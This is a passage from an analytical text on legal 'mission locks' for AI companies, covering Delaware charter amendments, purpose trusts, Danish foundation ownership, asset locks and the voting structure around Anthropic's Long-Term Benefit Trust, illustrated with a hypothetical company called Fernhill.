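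## Making a mission hard to change

A mission lock is any legal arrangement that makes a company's purpose hard to change or abandon. Fernhill's Class S clause is one, because nobody can delete it without the nonprofit's consent. Saying who can remove a lock, and by what vote, is more useful than calling it strong or weak. In an ordinary Delaware company, a majority of the directors and the holders of a majority of the votes can together rewrite the mission. Stronger locks require more votes, or the consent of someone who doesn't profit from the change.

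### How a charter changes

Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, lets a company "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its purposes. The board first adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must then approve it. Unvoted shares still count as outstanding, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Stockholders cannot start the process themselves, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* explains, though they can elect directors who will.

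A class of stock gets its own separate vote if the amendment would alter the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of that class for the worse. Delaware's courts read those words narrowly. When Fox and Snap changed their charters to shield officers from some lawsuits, holders of their Class A shares argued that the change took away their power to sue and so needed their separate approval. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in 2024, because that power belonged to all stockholders and not specifically to Class A. By the same reasoning, a class of shares for Fernhill's staff would get no separate vote on deleting the mission, but the Class S share would, since only that share carries the veto.

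A charter can also require a larger vote, called a supermajority. Under Section 242, only an 80% vote can repeal a clause that requires 80%. Otherwise a bare majority could first delete the supermajority clause and then delete the mission. But an 80% rule for amending the mission does not cover a merger or a sale of the business unless the charter lists them too.

British law calls this "entrenchment". A UK company normally changes its articles, the equivalent of a charter and bylaws combined, by special resolution, according to ACCA, a professional body for accountants. That takes 75% of the votes cast. Section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006* allows stricter conditions for chosen articles, but an entrenched article can still be changed by all the members acting together or by a court with the power to do so. A 2020 order removed the members' power to do this at the Scottish National Investment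 Bank. The Scottish government owns the whole bank, so it could otherwise have changed entrenched articles on its own.

### The vote to stop being a PBC

Delaware used to make PBC status hard to give up. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 122*, the 2013 act that created the PBC, required approval from two-thirds of every class of stock, including classes that normally could not vote. The same requirement applied to a merger that would leave stockholders with shares in a company without the same public benefit. In 2015 the legislature lowered the requirement to two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote.

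The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* repealed the special vote in 2020. A company can now give up PBC status, by amendment or merger, with the approval of a majority of its outstanding voting stock, unless its charter requires more. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020) explains that the old hurdles existed largely to protect stockholders from having their directors' duties changed without their agreement. The same amendments made it easier for an ordinary corporation to become a PBC, which had originally required approval from 90% of every class of stock. The legislature got more companies into the form by making it easier to leave, which is reasonable as a way to spread the form but makes it worse at binding a company to its mission.

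### Who could change Fernhill's mission

Suppose Fernhill becomes a PBC and sells shares to the public. Its founders keep stock with ten votes per share. The public, its staff and its strategic investors (a cloud provider and a chipmaker that also do business with it) hold ordinary stock. There is no Class S share.

| Group | Shares | Votes | Percentage of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 3.5 million | 35 million | 35% |
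| Staff | 10 million | 10 million | 10% |
| Strategic investors | 28 million | 28 million | 28% |
| Public | 27 million | 27 million | 27% |

The founders own about 5% of the shares, but when stock carries unequal votes, the Delaware Code bases every majority on votes rather than shares. If the board is willing to propose the change and each group votes as a bloc, the result depends on the threshold in the charter.

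| Vote needed | Who can remove the mission | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Any two of the founders, the strategic investors and the public | Nobody |
| 67% | The founders and any two other groups | The founders |
| 85% | The founders, the strategic investors and the public together | Any one of those three |

At the default threshold, the strategic investors and the public can remove the mission over the objections of everyone who works at Fernhill. Under the 2013 rule, the founders' ten-vote stock would have voted as a separate class, so the founders could have blocked the removal on their own.

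Not all stockholders vote. If the owners of 7 million public shares don't, only 93 million votes remain, but an 85% threshold still requires 85 million. The staff can then block a change with their 10 million votes. If 16 million votes aren't cast, nobody can change the mission, even if everyone who votes wants to. A very high threshold in a widely held company may therefore make the mission nearly permanent, whether or not the drafters intended that.

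The protection a voting threshold gives can also weaken without an amendment. If a change needs 67% of the votes, the founders can veto it only while they hold more than 33%. If the charter already authorizes enough ordinary shares, Fernhill's board can sell 7 million new ones to a friendly investor without asking the stockholders, and the founders drop to 32.7% and lose their veto. A court might object if the board did this purely to defeat the founders, but an AI company nearly always needs money.

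The founders might also sell. High-vote stock usually turns into ordinary stock when it changes hands, so Fernhill would then have 68.5 million votes in all. The strategic investors and the public, including whoever bought the founders' shares, would hold 58.5 million of them:

$$\frac{58.5}{68.5} = 85.4\%$$

At the 85% threshold, they could still remove the mission even if every employee voted against it. The protection a supermajority clause gives depends on who owns enough shares to block a change.

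### Giving the votes to a trust

A purpose trust deals with that weakness by holding votes for a stated purpose. According to Cooley GO, a law firm's website for startups, the trust usually owns a golden share or a block of voting stock, and its trustees can veto charter amendments or a sale of the company. Unlike an ordinary trust, a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can complain if the trustees misbehave, so its founding agreement often names a "trust protector" or a committee to supervise them.

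The clothing company Patagonia adopted this structure in 2022. The family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, put all the voting stock, 2% of the total, into a purpose trust and gave the other 98% to a nonprofit that fights climate change. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust instead gets its influence by electing directors, without holding most of the ordinary votes or most of the economic value.

Cooley GO warns that these trusts are slow and expensive to draft, that vetoes can delay deals, and that investors are unsure how to assess them. It says the trusts suit later-stage companies better than startups seeking venture capital. Giving founders extra votes costs less, but the first venture investors often insist on removing those votes. A company can most easily adopt a mission lock before it has outside investors, which is also when it has the least money for lawyers.

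If founders transfer their votes to a trust, the mission's protection depends on the trust agreement. If the trustees can amend that agreement, or the company's chief executive can appoint and dismiss trustees, the votes may protect the mission no better than they did when the founders held them.

### Foundations as owners

The best evidence on durable ownership comes from Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, but holds about 77% of the votes, because its unlisted shares each carry ten times the votes of a listed share. The foundation's charter forbids it to sell these high-vote shares. The foundation has no owners, and a state authority supervises such foundations and must approve changes to their charters. Outside investors have still put up most of the equity, for which they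 receive dividends and any gains or losses on their shares, though they have no prospect of taking control.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, a 2018 study by Steen Thomsen and three colleagues, found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates often quote Danish figures in which about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of other companies. Investors don't seem to get worse results from foundation ownership. In 2004 Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed companies under foundation control did at least as well as other Danish companies on stock returns and accounting profits. Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann later compared 113 foundation-owned companies with one another, using data from 2003 to 2008, and found that companies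 did better where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management.

The structure probably explains only part of the survival gap. Founders seldom give a failing business to a foundation, so the group starts with companies that had already done well. A company can also survive without keeping to its mission. Part of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's purpose is to give its companies a stable basis for their business, and a foundation with that purpose would have good reason to let Fernhill release its model rather than run out of cash. The Danish evidence does answer the common objection that a company must be badly run if its controlling owner has no personal stake in its profits.

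Foundation control also gives a small group a great deal of power. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation on how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chair became chair of the company's board the next month. Other investors owned 72% of the stock but could do little except sell their shares.

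American companies rarely copy the model, partly because federal tax law generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from holding more than 20% of a company's votes.

### Locking up the money

Some countries lock a company's assets instead of its votes. In the UK, a community interest company (CIC) trades for the benefit of a community. It may not transfer assets for less than market value, except to a charity or another body with the same restriction, or for the community's benefit. Dividends to private shareholders may not exceed 35% of its distributable profits. If it closes, whatever remains after it pays its debts goes to another asset-locked body. A CIC cannot turn itself into an ordinary company, and a regulator must approve changes to its stated purpose.

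Germany is considering something stricter. The 2025 coalition agreement promised a new legal form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, or company with locked assets. The justice and finance ministries' *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026) would require such a company to keep all its profits. Members who left would get back no more than they had put in, and after a liquidation any surplus would go to another company of the same kind or to the treasury. The company could not convert into another German legal form, and could move elsewhere in the European Union only by adopting a comparable lock. An auditing association would check compliance. To remove the profit motive from decisions completely, the ministries would also ban bonuses and loans tied to results.

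Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2026), a free-market think tank, calls the proposal a "romantic nightmare" that would produce dead capital and paralysis. The German bar association, in *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (Deutscher Anwaltverein, 2026), warns of the dangers of an "eternity guarantee" and expects financing to become harder. The Greens support the form but dislike the ministries' version. In their motion, *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026), they ask the government to allow profit-sharing loans and performance pay. They also cite a 2021 survey in which 72% of 417 family businesses welcomed the idea and 42% could imagine using it. In early November 2026, a critic's press release, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge*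 (2026), still described the form as a government plan.

An asset lock would be a poor fit for a leading AI company. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, according to figures Lévesque cites, and investors don't supply that much without a share of the profits. Asset locks also control where the money goes more than what the company does. A CIC could sell the weights of a dangerous model to anyone who paid the full market price. At Fernhill, a lock might weaken the directors' personal interest in a release, but the company would still be short of cash and have fewer ways to raise it.

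For the German framework, the ministries are considering letting founders add other clauses that nobody could ever change, such as on the company's line of business or whether it may be sold. This would come closer to a mission lock, and the release rule might fit under such a provision. The Greens oppose a compulsory purpose, arguing that a company must be able to adapt.

### Ways around a lock

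People who want to escape a mission can usually do so without repealing it, for example through a merger that replaces the old charter with the buyer's. Delaware courts treat mergers and charter amendments as legally separate, so a class of shares that can veto an amendment may be unable to veto a merger with the same effect. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred stockholders won the right to vote on a merger because their charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Stockholders in an earlier case involving Warner Communications got no vote because their charter lacked those words. Fernhill's Class S clause mentions mergers for this reason.

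Selling the business is another way around a mission. Stockholders must approve a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets, but the board can license a single model without their approval. A company can also leave Delaware by converting into a company governed by another state's law. Until 2022 this required the consent of every stockholder, but it now normally requires only a majority of the voting stock.

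In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's roughly 70 employees and licensed its models without taking ownership of the company. Inflection was a PBC that had raised $1.3 billion the year before to build a personal chatbot. The hires included two of its three co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for the license and partly for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Investors got their money back with a modest profit. Inflection kept its charter, its PBC status and its stated benefit, but turned to selling AI services to businesses.

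No charter could have stopped those employees from leaving, and California, where Inflection was based, does not enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. But the company itself granted the license and promised not to sue, and a charter can require an outsider's consent to both. Without the license and the promise, Inflection's investors would have had much less reason to cooperate. Britain's competition authority decided that the hiring and the license together amounted to a merger, although it let the deal stand. A mission clause could likewise treat a license as a sale of the company if the buyer is also hiring most of the company's technical staff.

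Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, faced almost no barrier to dropping its legal commitment to a mission. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, which resembles Delaware's on this point. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. No outsider had to consent to xAI's change, and more than a year passed before the change drew much notice.

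DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence after Google bought the London laboratory in 2014. One of their proposals was a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, on the argument that a single company should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had told staff the talks were over and that Google had refused. By then, Google owned all the stock and paid for the research. Founders who want legal protection for a mission need to negotiate it before the sale, while the buyer still needs their agreement.

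### The case against strong locks

The people who write a mission may be wrong, and making it hard to change makes their mistake hard to correct. Beryl Buck, a Californian widow who died in 1975, left oil stock to help the needy of Marin County and support other charitable work there. The stock was thought to be worth around $10 million, but after Shell bought the oil company it was worth more than $250 million, and Marin was one of the richest counties in the country. The foundation in charge asked a court for permission to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but the judge refused in 1986.

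AI changes faster than a county does. If Fernhill's charter named a particular test for biological weapons risk and required 85% of the votes to change it, the test might be useless within two years, either because newer models could recognize it and behave well or because it failed harmless models for knowing textbook biology. The strategic investors, who together hold 28% of the votes, could then block a stricter test as well as a weaker one. It would be better for the charter to make it hard to change who chooses the test, and to leave the choice itself to the independent directors and the nonprofit.

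Making a mission hard to change can also make a bad guardian hard to remove. The nonprofit that holds the Class S share could go bankrupt, fall under a competitor's influence, or start to put its own importance ahead of safety. Fried and Reiter's worry about directors whom investors cannot dismiss applies more strongly here, because a badly chosen shareholder might remain in place for a century.

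Defenders of strong locks answer that the opposite mistake is worse. A company that holds back a model this year can usually release it next year, but it cannot recall published weights. This is a good argument for making a release hard to approve, but a weaker one for making the rule itself impossible to change, since an unchangeable rule also prevents improvements and some delays also cause deaths.

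Denmark's foundations suggest a sensible compromise. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own at least 51% of the brewer's shares. In 2007 the foundation got the charter changed so that it could hold as little as a quarter of the capital, provided it kept a majority of the votes. Carlsberg could then sell new stock to help pay for a large acquisition without the foundation giving up control. Neither Carlsberg's managers nor its other stockholders could have changed the charter alone.

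Fernhill could do something similar by contract and charter. Any change that weakened the release rule would need the nonprofit's consent and two stockholder votes a year apart, so that stockholders could not rush it through during a cash crisis or after a competitor's launch. A court could transfer the Class S share to another safety nonprofit if the first one closed or plainly abandoned its purpose. The charter would have to bar the investors from choosing the replacement.

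## Anthropic's trust and its power to elect directors

Fernhill's Class S share lets a nonprofit block a model release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) also holds a single special share, but that share lets it elect and remove most of the company's directors. The trustees can't block a release themselves, though they can choose directors who would. How effective this power is depends on voting rules that Anthropic rewrote for its stock market listing in November 2026.

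### The 2023 design

PBC status lets directors put the mission ahead of profit, but stockholders elect most directors and would rather they put profit first. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an attempt to fix this by giving directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance mission and profit when a decision would affect people far beyond the company.

Anthropic set up the structure when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. It amended its charter to create Class T stock and issued all of it to a new Delaware purpose trust, whose purpose matches the company's own. The trust has five trustee seats, and its terms are meant to keep trustees free of any financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. They do this by majority vote, according to *Anthropic After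 the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone.

The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages tied to dates and to how much money Anthropic had raised. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, ordered the charter from the State of Delaware. According to his *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), the last stage could begin once the board found that the company had raised $6 billion. Linking the trust's power to fundraising was sensible, because a company that has raised more money can build more capable models and has more investors to please.

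The trust was slow to use its rights. It planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but as Stein-Perlman noted on his website, AI Lab Watch, the choice of Jay Kreps was not announced until May 2024. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026. Kreps resigned that May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. The empty seat, which only the trustees could fill, was still vacant in late October, so the trust had gone about five months without the board majority it was entitled to elect.

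The charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice of a model transfer would help against a sale of weights like the one to Fernhill Cloud. But the trustees could not veto a transfer, so they would have to persuade the directors to stop it or replace the directors before it went through.

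### What the trustees cannot do

The trustees can advise Anthropic, but their real power is over who sits on the board. Anthropic's prospectus says that neither the trust nor its trustees have authority over daily management or setting strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Four days before the prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had made the trust sound more powerful, describing it as able to block important decisions.

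The one partial exception is that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the trust's approval when the company relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, though the board can rewrite that policy.

The trustees also cannot tell directors how to vote, because the directors they elect owe the same duties as any other director. If the trustees dislike a director's vote, their remedy is to remove the director.

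The trustees also have to recognize when removing a director is justified. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was vacant. None of the four built a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, had, but he left in April 2024 for a government job testing AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds are more useful for picking directors than for judging whether a director was wrong to accept the engineers' assurances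 about a filter, though trustees can ask for expert advice.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. The cover of its prospectus describes what each one does.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N (Anthropic's) | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
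| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, from one share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors, from one share | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google held 13.4%, according to Zinner, but neither can vote those shares in general votes. If they sell their Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to voting Class A shares. That dilutes other Class A holders but leaves the founders with 50.1% of the vote. Suppliers who own stock also have contracts with Anthropic that affect when it can draw on promised financing. Such a contract could give a supplier more influence than a few percent of the votes, though Zinner cautions that the contracts are not evidence that any supplier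 has used them this way.

Anthropic put another 846.8 million of its Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. These shares give the fund no general votes, but they were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The fund can give money to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways.

### Who wins an ordinary vote

Suppose stockholders vote on a pension fund's proposal that Anthropic publish the results of every failed safety test, and four of the seven co-founders oppose it. A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so all of its votes go against the proposal. Even if every Class A holder votes in favor, the proposal loses by 50.1% to 49.9%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that Class A holders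 "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

The founders' voting power depends little on how much of the company they own. The seven founders each hold about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. The remaining 5 million or so shares would be worth about $400 million at the offer price. If all seven did this, they would own around 0.2% of the company and still control 50.1% of the general votes.

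If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favor a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favor. The Class F votes then also split 60 to 40, and the merger gets 60% of the total. The Class A holders, whom the founders would normally outvote, therefore decide the result.

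A founder can lose membership in the group by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters story. Successors can count toward the minimum number of founders, according to the same story. The Class F share goes away once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. The Class T share, by contrast, has no expiration date. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic while enough of them stay, and that the trust will run it afterward.

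The board would also change at that point. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL in October 2026, reports that the directors would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. This would slow an outsider who bought Class A stock to win seats, but it could also slow the trust. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Unless Anthropic's charter overrides that rule for the trust's seats, the trustees would lose the power to dismiss a director merely for being too willing to release models.

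### Who fills each seat

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, so the founders can choose all three. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair, hold two of them. The trust fills the other four. In October 2026 the directors in those seats were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee.

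The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors without cause, because Delaware law gives that right only to the class that elected them. For the same reason, the trustees can't remove the Amodeis from the board. But the four directors the trust chooses have enough votes to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive.

The trust has less control over one of those four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that the trust has one "designated" director. When the trust nominates this director, or removes the director without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote. The trust therefore fills three seats freely, the founders fill three, and the employees may have the final vote on the seventh.

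Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on that nominating committee, so she can help challenge the trust's choice of director. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to leave nominations to independent directors, but it exempts "controlled" companies, and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board.

### How to overrule or end the trust

The charter defines what the Class T share can do, while a separate trust agreement governs the trustees who hold it. An opponent could try to change either document, and each change would need different approvals.

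| Change | Source of the rule | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the trust's choice of designated director | Rules adopted for the listing | The nominating committee, then the employees |
| Weaken the Class T share by charter amendment | Delaware statute | The board, holders of a majority of the general votes, and the trust |
| Turn the Class T share into ordinary stock | Charter in force before the listing | The trust and a supermajority of several other classes |
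| Amend the trust with the trustees' consent | Trust agreement | The trustees and the stockholders |
| Amend the trust without the trustees' consent | Trust agreement | A supermajority of stockholders |

The second row follows from Delaware's rule on class votes. In October 2026, loops read the charter, found no clause that would let other stockholders override the trust, and reasoned that any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

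The trust's designers, Yale law professor John Morley and two lawyers from Wilson Sonsini, had already described that power in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Wilson Sonsini also worked on Anthropic's listing. The article sets out three ways to amend the trust, two of which are in the last two rows of the table. The third allowed the trustees and directors to make changes together, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. By Zinner's dating, that route closed in February 2026.

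Morley and his co-authors did not give the size of the supermajority. Stein-Perlman found that the 2024 charter set thresholds of 75% of the voting stock at first, rising to 85% a year after the last stage of the phase-in. He could not see whether the trust agreement used the same thresholds.

Both percentages may no longer apply, because Anthropic has since changed its charter and its electorate. The Reuters story on KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the Class T share to go away, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", but does not give the vote required. It adds that even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions leave directors a lot of discretion, as MPower's stockholders learned.

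The old percentages can still show how much the founders' new share matters. Suppose that ending the trust took 85% of the general votes. The founders would start with 50.1% and need the rest from Class A holders:

$$\frac{85 - 50.1}{49.9} \approx 70\%$$

The founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes, or about half if the threshold were 75%. Class A holders could not reach either threshold without the founders, unless the founders deadlocked and their votes were divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If the trust agreement counts votes differently, for example by ignoring the Class F share, investors could have much more power.

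Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. They could do this at least through the contest over the designated seat. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, which fits that reading.

A merger might get around these protections, because the class vote that protects the Class T share from charter amendments may not cover mergers. A merger needs the approval of a majority of the board and, normally, of the voting stock. The founders hold a majority of the voting stock, and on a full board their three directors need only one more vote. Unless the charter requires the trust's consent to a merger, as Fernhill's Class S clause requires the nonprofit's, the trust could stop the merger only by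 acting before the board voted and replacing the director who would side with the founders.

### Is the trust powerless?

People have disagreed about stockholders' power to overrule the trust since Anthropic announced it. The trust's designers presented this power as a "failsafe" against bad trustees. If five people with no money at stake proved foolish or came under someone else's influence, stockholders could amend the trust. The designers also called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and experiments need a way to correct mistakes. They thought the majority required for amendments should rise as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

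In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman argued that the failsafe might leave the trust with no real power. He said outsiders couldn't judge the trust without knowing how large a supermajority the failsafe required and who controlled the votes. If a few friendly investors could reach the threshold, trustees might avoid a serious confrontation for fear that it could end the trust. He was also suspicious of a provision that let the company and certain long-standing stockholders enforce the trust, since they might use it against the trustees. When he read the charter later that year, he learned the thresholds, but he still couldn't see the trust agreement.

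One reply is that the trust's power matters even though it is limited. The trust can elect most of the board, and removing that right would take a public fight that could embarrass Anthropic and drive away staff. Fried and Reiter go further and argue that the arrangement is workable because investors can end it. Investors can more easily accept a trust that they can end in an extreme case, so the trust is more likely to survive in a company that needs their money.

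Both sides argued mainly about investors. In June 2026, the headline of Gioino's Fortune article was still a warning that Wall Street could veto the safety mission. But if the override counts general votes, the Class F share now prevents public investors from forming a supermajority against the founders. The founders and their employees are then the people best placed to overrule the trust.

That probably helps the mission in the short run, because the founders have more reason to care about it than an index fund does. But it makes the trust a weaker check on the founders. They will seldom need restraining while they stay committed to safety, but if they become too eager to release models, the trustees may have to challenge them using a fourth seat that depends on the employees. Stokel-Walker recalls that OpenAI's employees revolted in 2023 against the board that had dismissed Sam Altman.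 Anthropic's staff may be more attached to safety than most, but many also own stock that could lose value if a model is delayed.

The trust has already chosen well-known directors and can keep choosing them, so calling it powerless goes too far. But those appointments don't show what the trustees would do if they thought a profitable model should not be released and the founders disagreed.

### The release rule with a trust behind it

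Suppose Fernhill copies Anthropic's structure. A trust elects Fernhill's four independent directors, including one designated director, and the founders elect the other three. The new model fails the biological weapons test. The founders' three directors and two of the independent directors favor release, and the other two independent directors oppose it. The trustees think the model is too dangerous.

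Without the release rule, the chief executive can release the model unless a majority of the board intervenes. The trustees need four votes to stop the release and have two. They could remove the two independents who disagree and elect replacements, but if either is the designated director, the nominating committee can send the removal to the employees. The trustees would also have to find people willing to join the board during a dispute, and those people would need to study the test results before voting. The chief executive could release the model in the meantime.

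If Fernhill's charter contains the release rule, the two opponents are enough to block the model's release. Release requires the votes of three independent directors and only two favor it, so the trustees don't have to replace anyone. Even if all four independents favored release, the trust could block it by replacing two of the three directors it can remove freely. The rule cuts the number of directors the trust needs to block release from four to two and makes the contested seat much less important.

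The trustees still can't refuse the release themselves. If they thought Fernhill was being too cautious, they could also use their power to replace the two directors who opposed the release with people who would approve it. The trustees also need to hear about a failed test in time, which Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't guarantee. Fernhill's charter should require the testers to send a failed result to the trustees and the directors on the same day, and forbid a release until both have had time to act.

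## What a charity can require of a for-profit subsidiary

Anthropic's trust serves a purpose that the company chose, and a large enough vote of stockholders can end the trust. A charity controls OpenAI's for-profit company. A charity has no stockholders, and the law requires it to use everything it owns for its purpose, so its control looks much harder to undo. But that purpose binds only the charity. How far the charity can impose its purpose on a company depends on the company's legal form and on who else owns it.

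### Assets dedicated to a purpose

A charitable corporation owns outright the money people give it, but may spend it only on the purposes in its founding document. If it sells a building, it must use the proceeds for those purposes too. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, explain that if a charity closes, federal tax law requires whatever remains after it pays its debts to go to another charity or to a government for public use.

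These rules protect the value of an asset better than they protect its use. A charity that owned an AI laboratory might be allowed to sell it to a careless competitor, as long as the competitor paid full price and the charity's directors honestly thought the money would serve its purpose better than the laboratory.

A charity can also change its purpose. Under its 2015 certificate, OpenAI was to fund AI research and seek to release the technology openly "when applicable". By April 2025, its purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, according to an open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI employees, lawyers and others. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

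States differ on whether a charity that changes its purpose must keep using its existing money for the old one. *Mission Accountability in Charitable Corporations* (Katz 2005) quotes a rule that lets a charitable corporation spend unrestricted money on either purpose. Aprill and colleagues point to Delaware case law that ties a charity's general assets to that charity's own purposes.

### What a charity's directors owe

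A founder can set up a charity as a trust or as a corporation. Trustees must follow the terms of the trust document and can almost never do business with the trust themselves. Directors of a charitable corporation have more freedom.

*Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) concerned a family foundation that sold a large block of stock back to Alleghany, a company in which all four of the foundation's directors owned shares. Delaware's attorney general asked the court to apply strict trust rules. The Delaware Supreme Court refused because the founder had chosen to create a corporation. It instead required proof that the sale was entirely fair to the foundation, and found that the sale met that standard.

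The court still said that people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that they exceed their powers if they do something that clearly threatens those goals. Unlike a PBC's directors, they have no stockholders' profits to weigh. But judges won't second-guess their honest views on how best to serve the charity's purpose, so two charities with identical purposes could lawfully make opposite decisions about the same AI model.

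The attorney general also objected to the way Fred Kirby, who ran the foundation, had used its shares to vote himself onto the boards of Alleghany, American Express and two other companies. The court knew of no rule against this, provided it did not threaten or harm the foundation. That condition could matter to a charity that controls an AI company. The charity's votes are an asset, and its directors would be misusing them if they kept re-electing people they knew were endangering its purpose.

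### Where the purpose stops

A subsidiary is a separate legal person. If a cancer charity owns a chocolate company, the company does not have to fight cancer. The charity owns the company's shares, but the company's cash belongs to the company until it pays a dividend. Similarly, the OpenAI Foundation must use its shares and its power to appoint directors for its purpose, but this duty does not automatically pass to the directors of the for-profit company.

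The gap hardly matters if the charity owns the whole company. In 1986, the day before Panhandle Eastern, a gas pipeline company, was to distribute all the stock of its subsidiary Anadarko to its own stockholders, Anadarko's directors voted three to two for contracts that heavily favored Panhandle. By Anadarko's account, one of them settled Panhandle's past obligations for less than ten cents on the dollar. Anadarko later sued and lost. Walsh (1988), in *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.*, explained for the Delaware Supreme Court that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and its stockholders. If a charity owned all of Fernhill, Fernhill's directors could put safety first because their only stockholder wanted them to.

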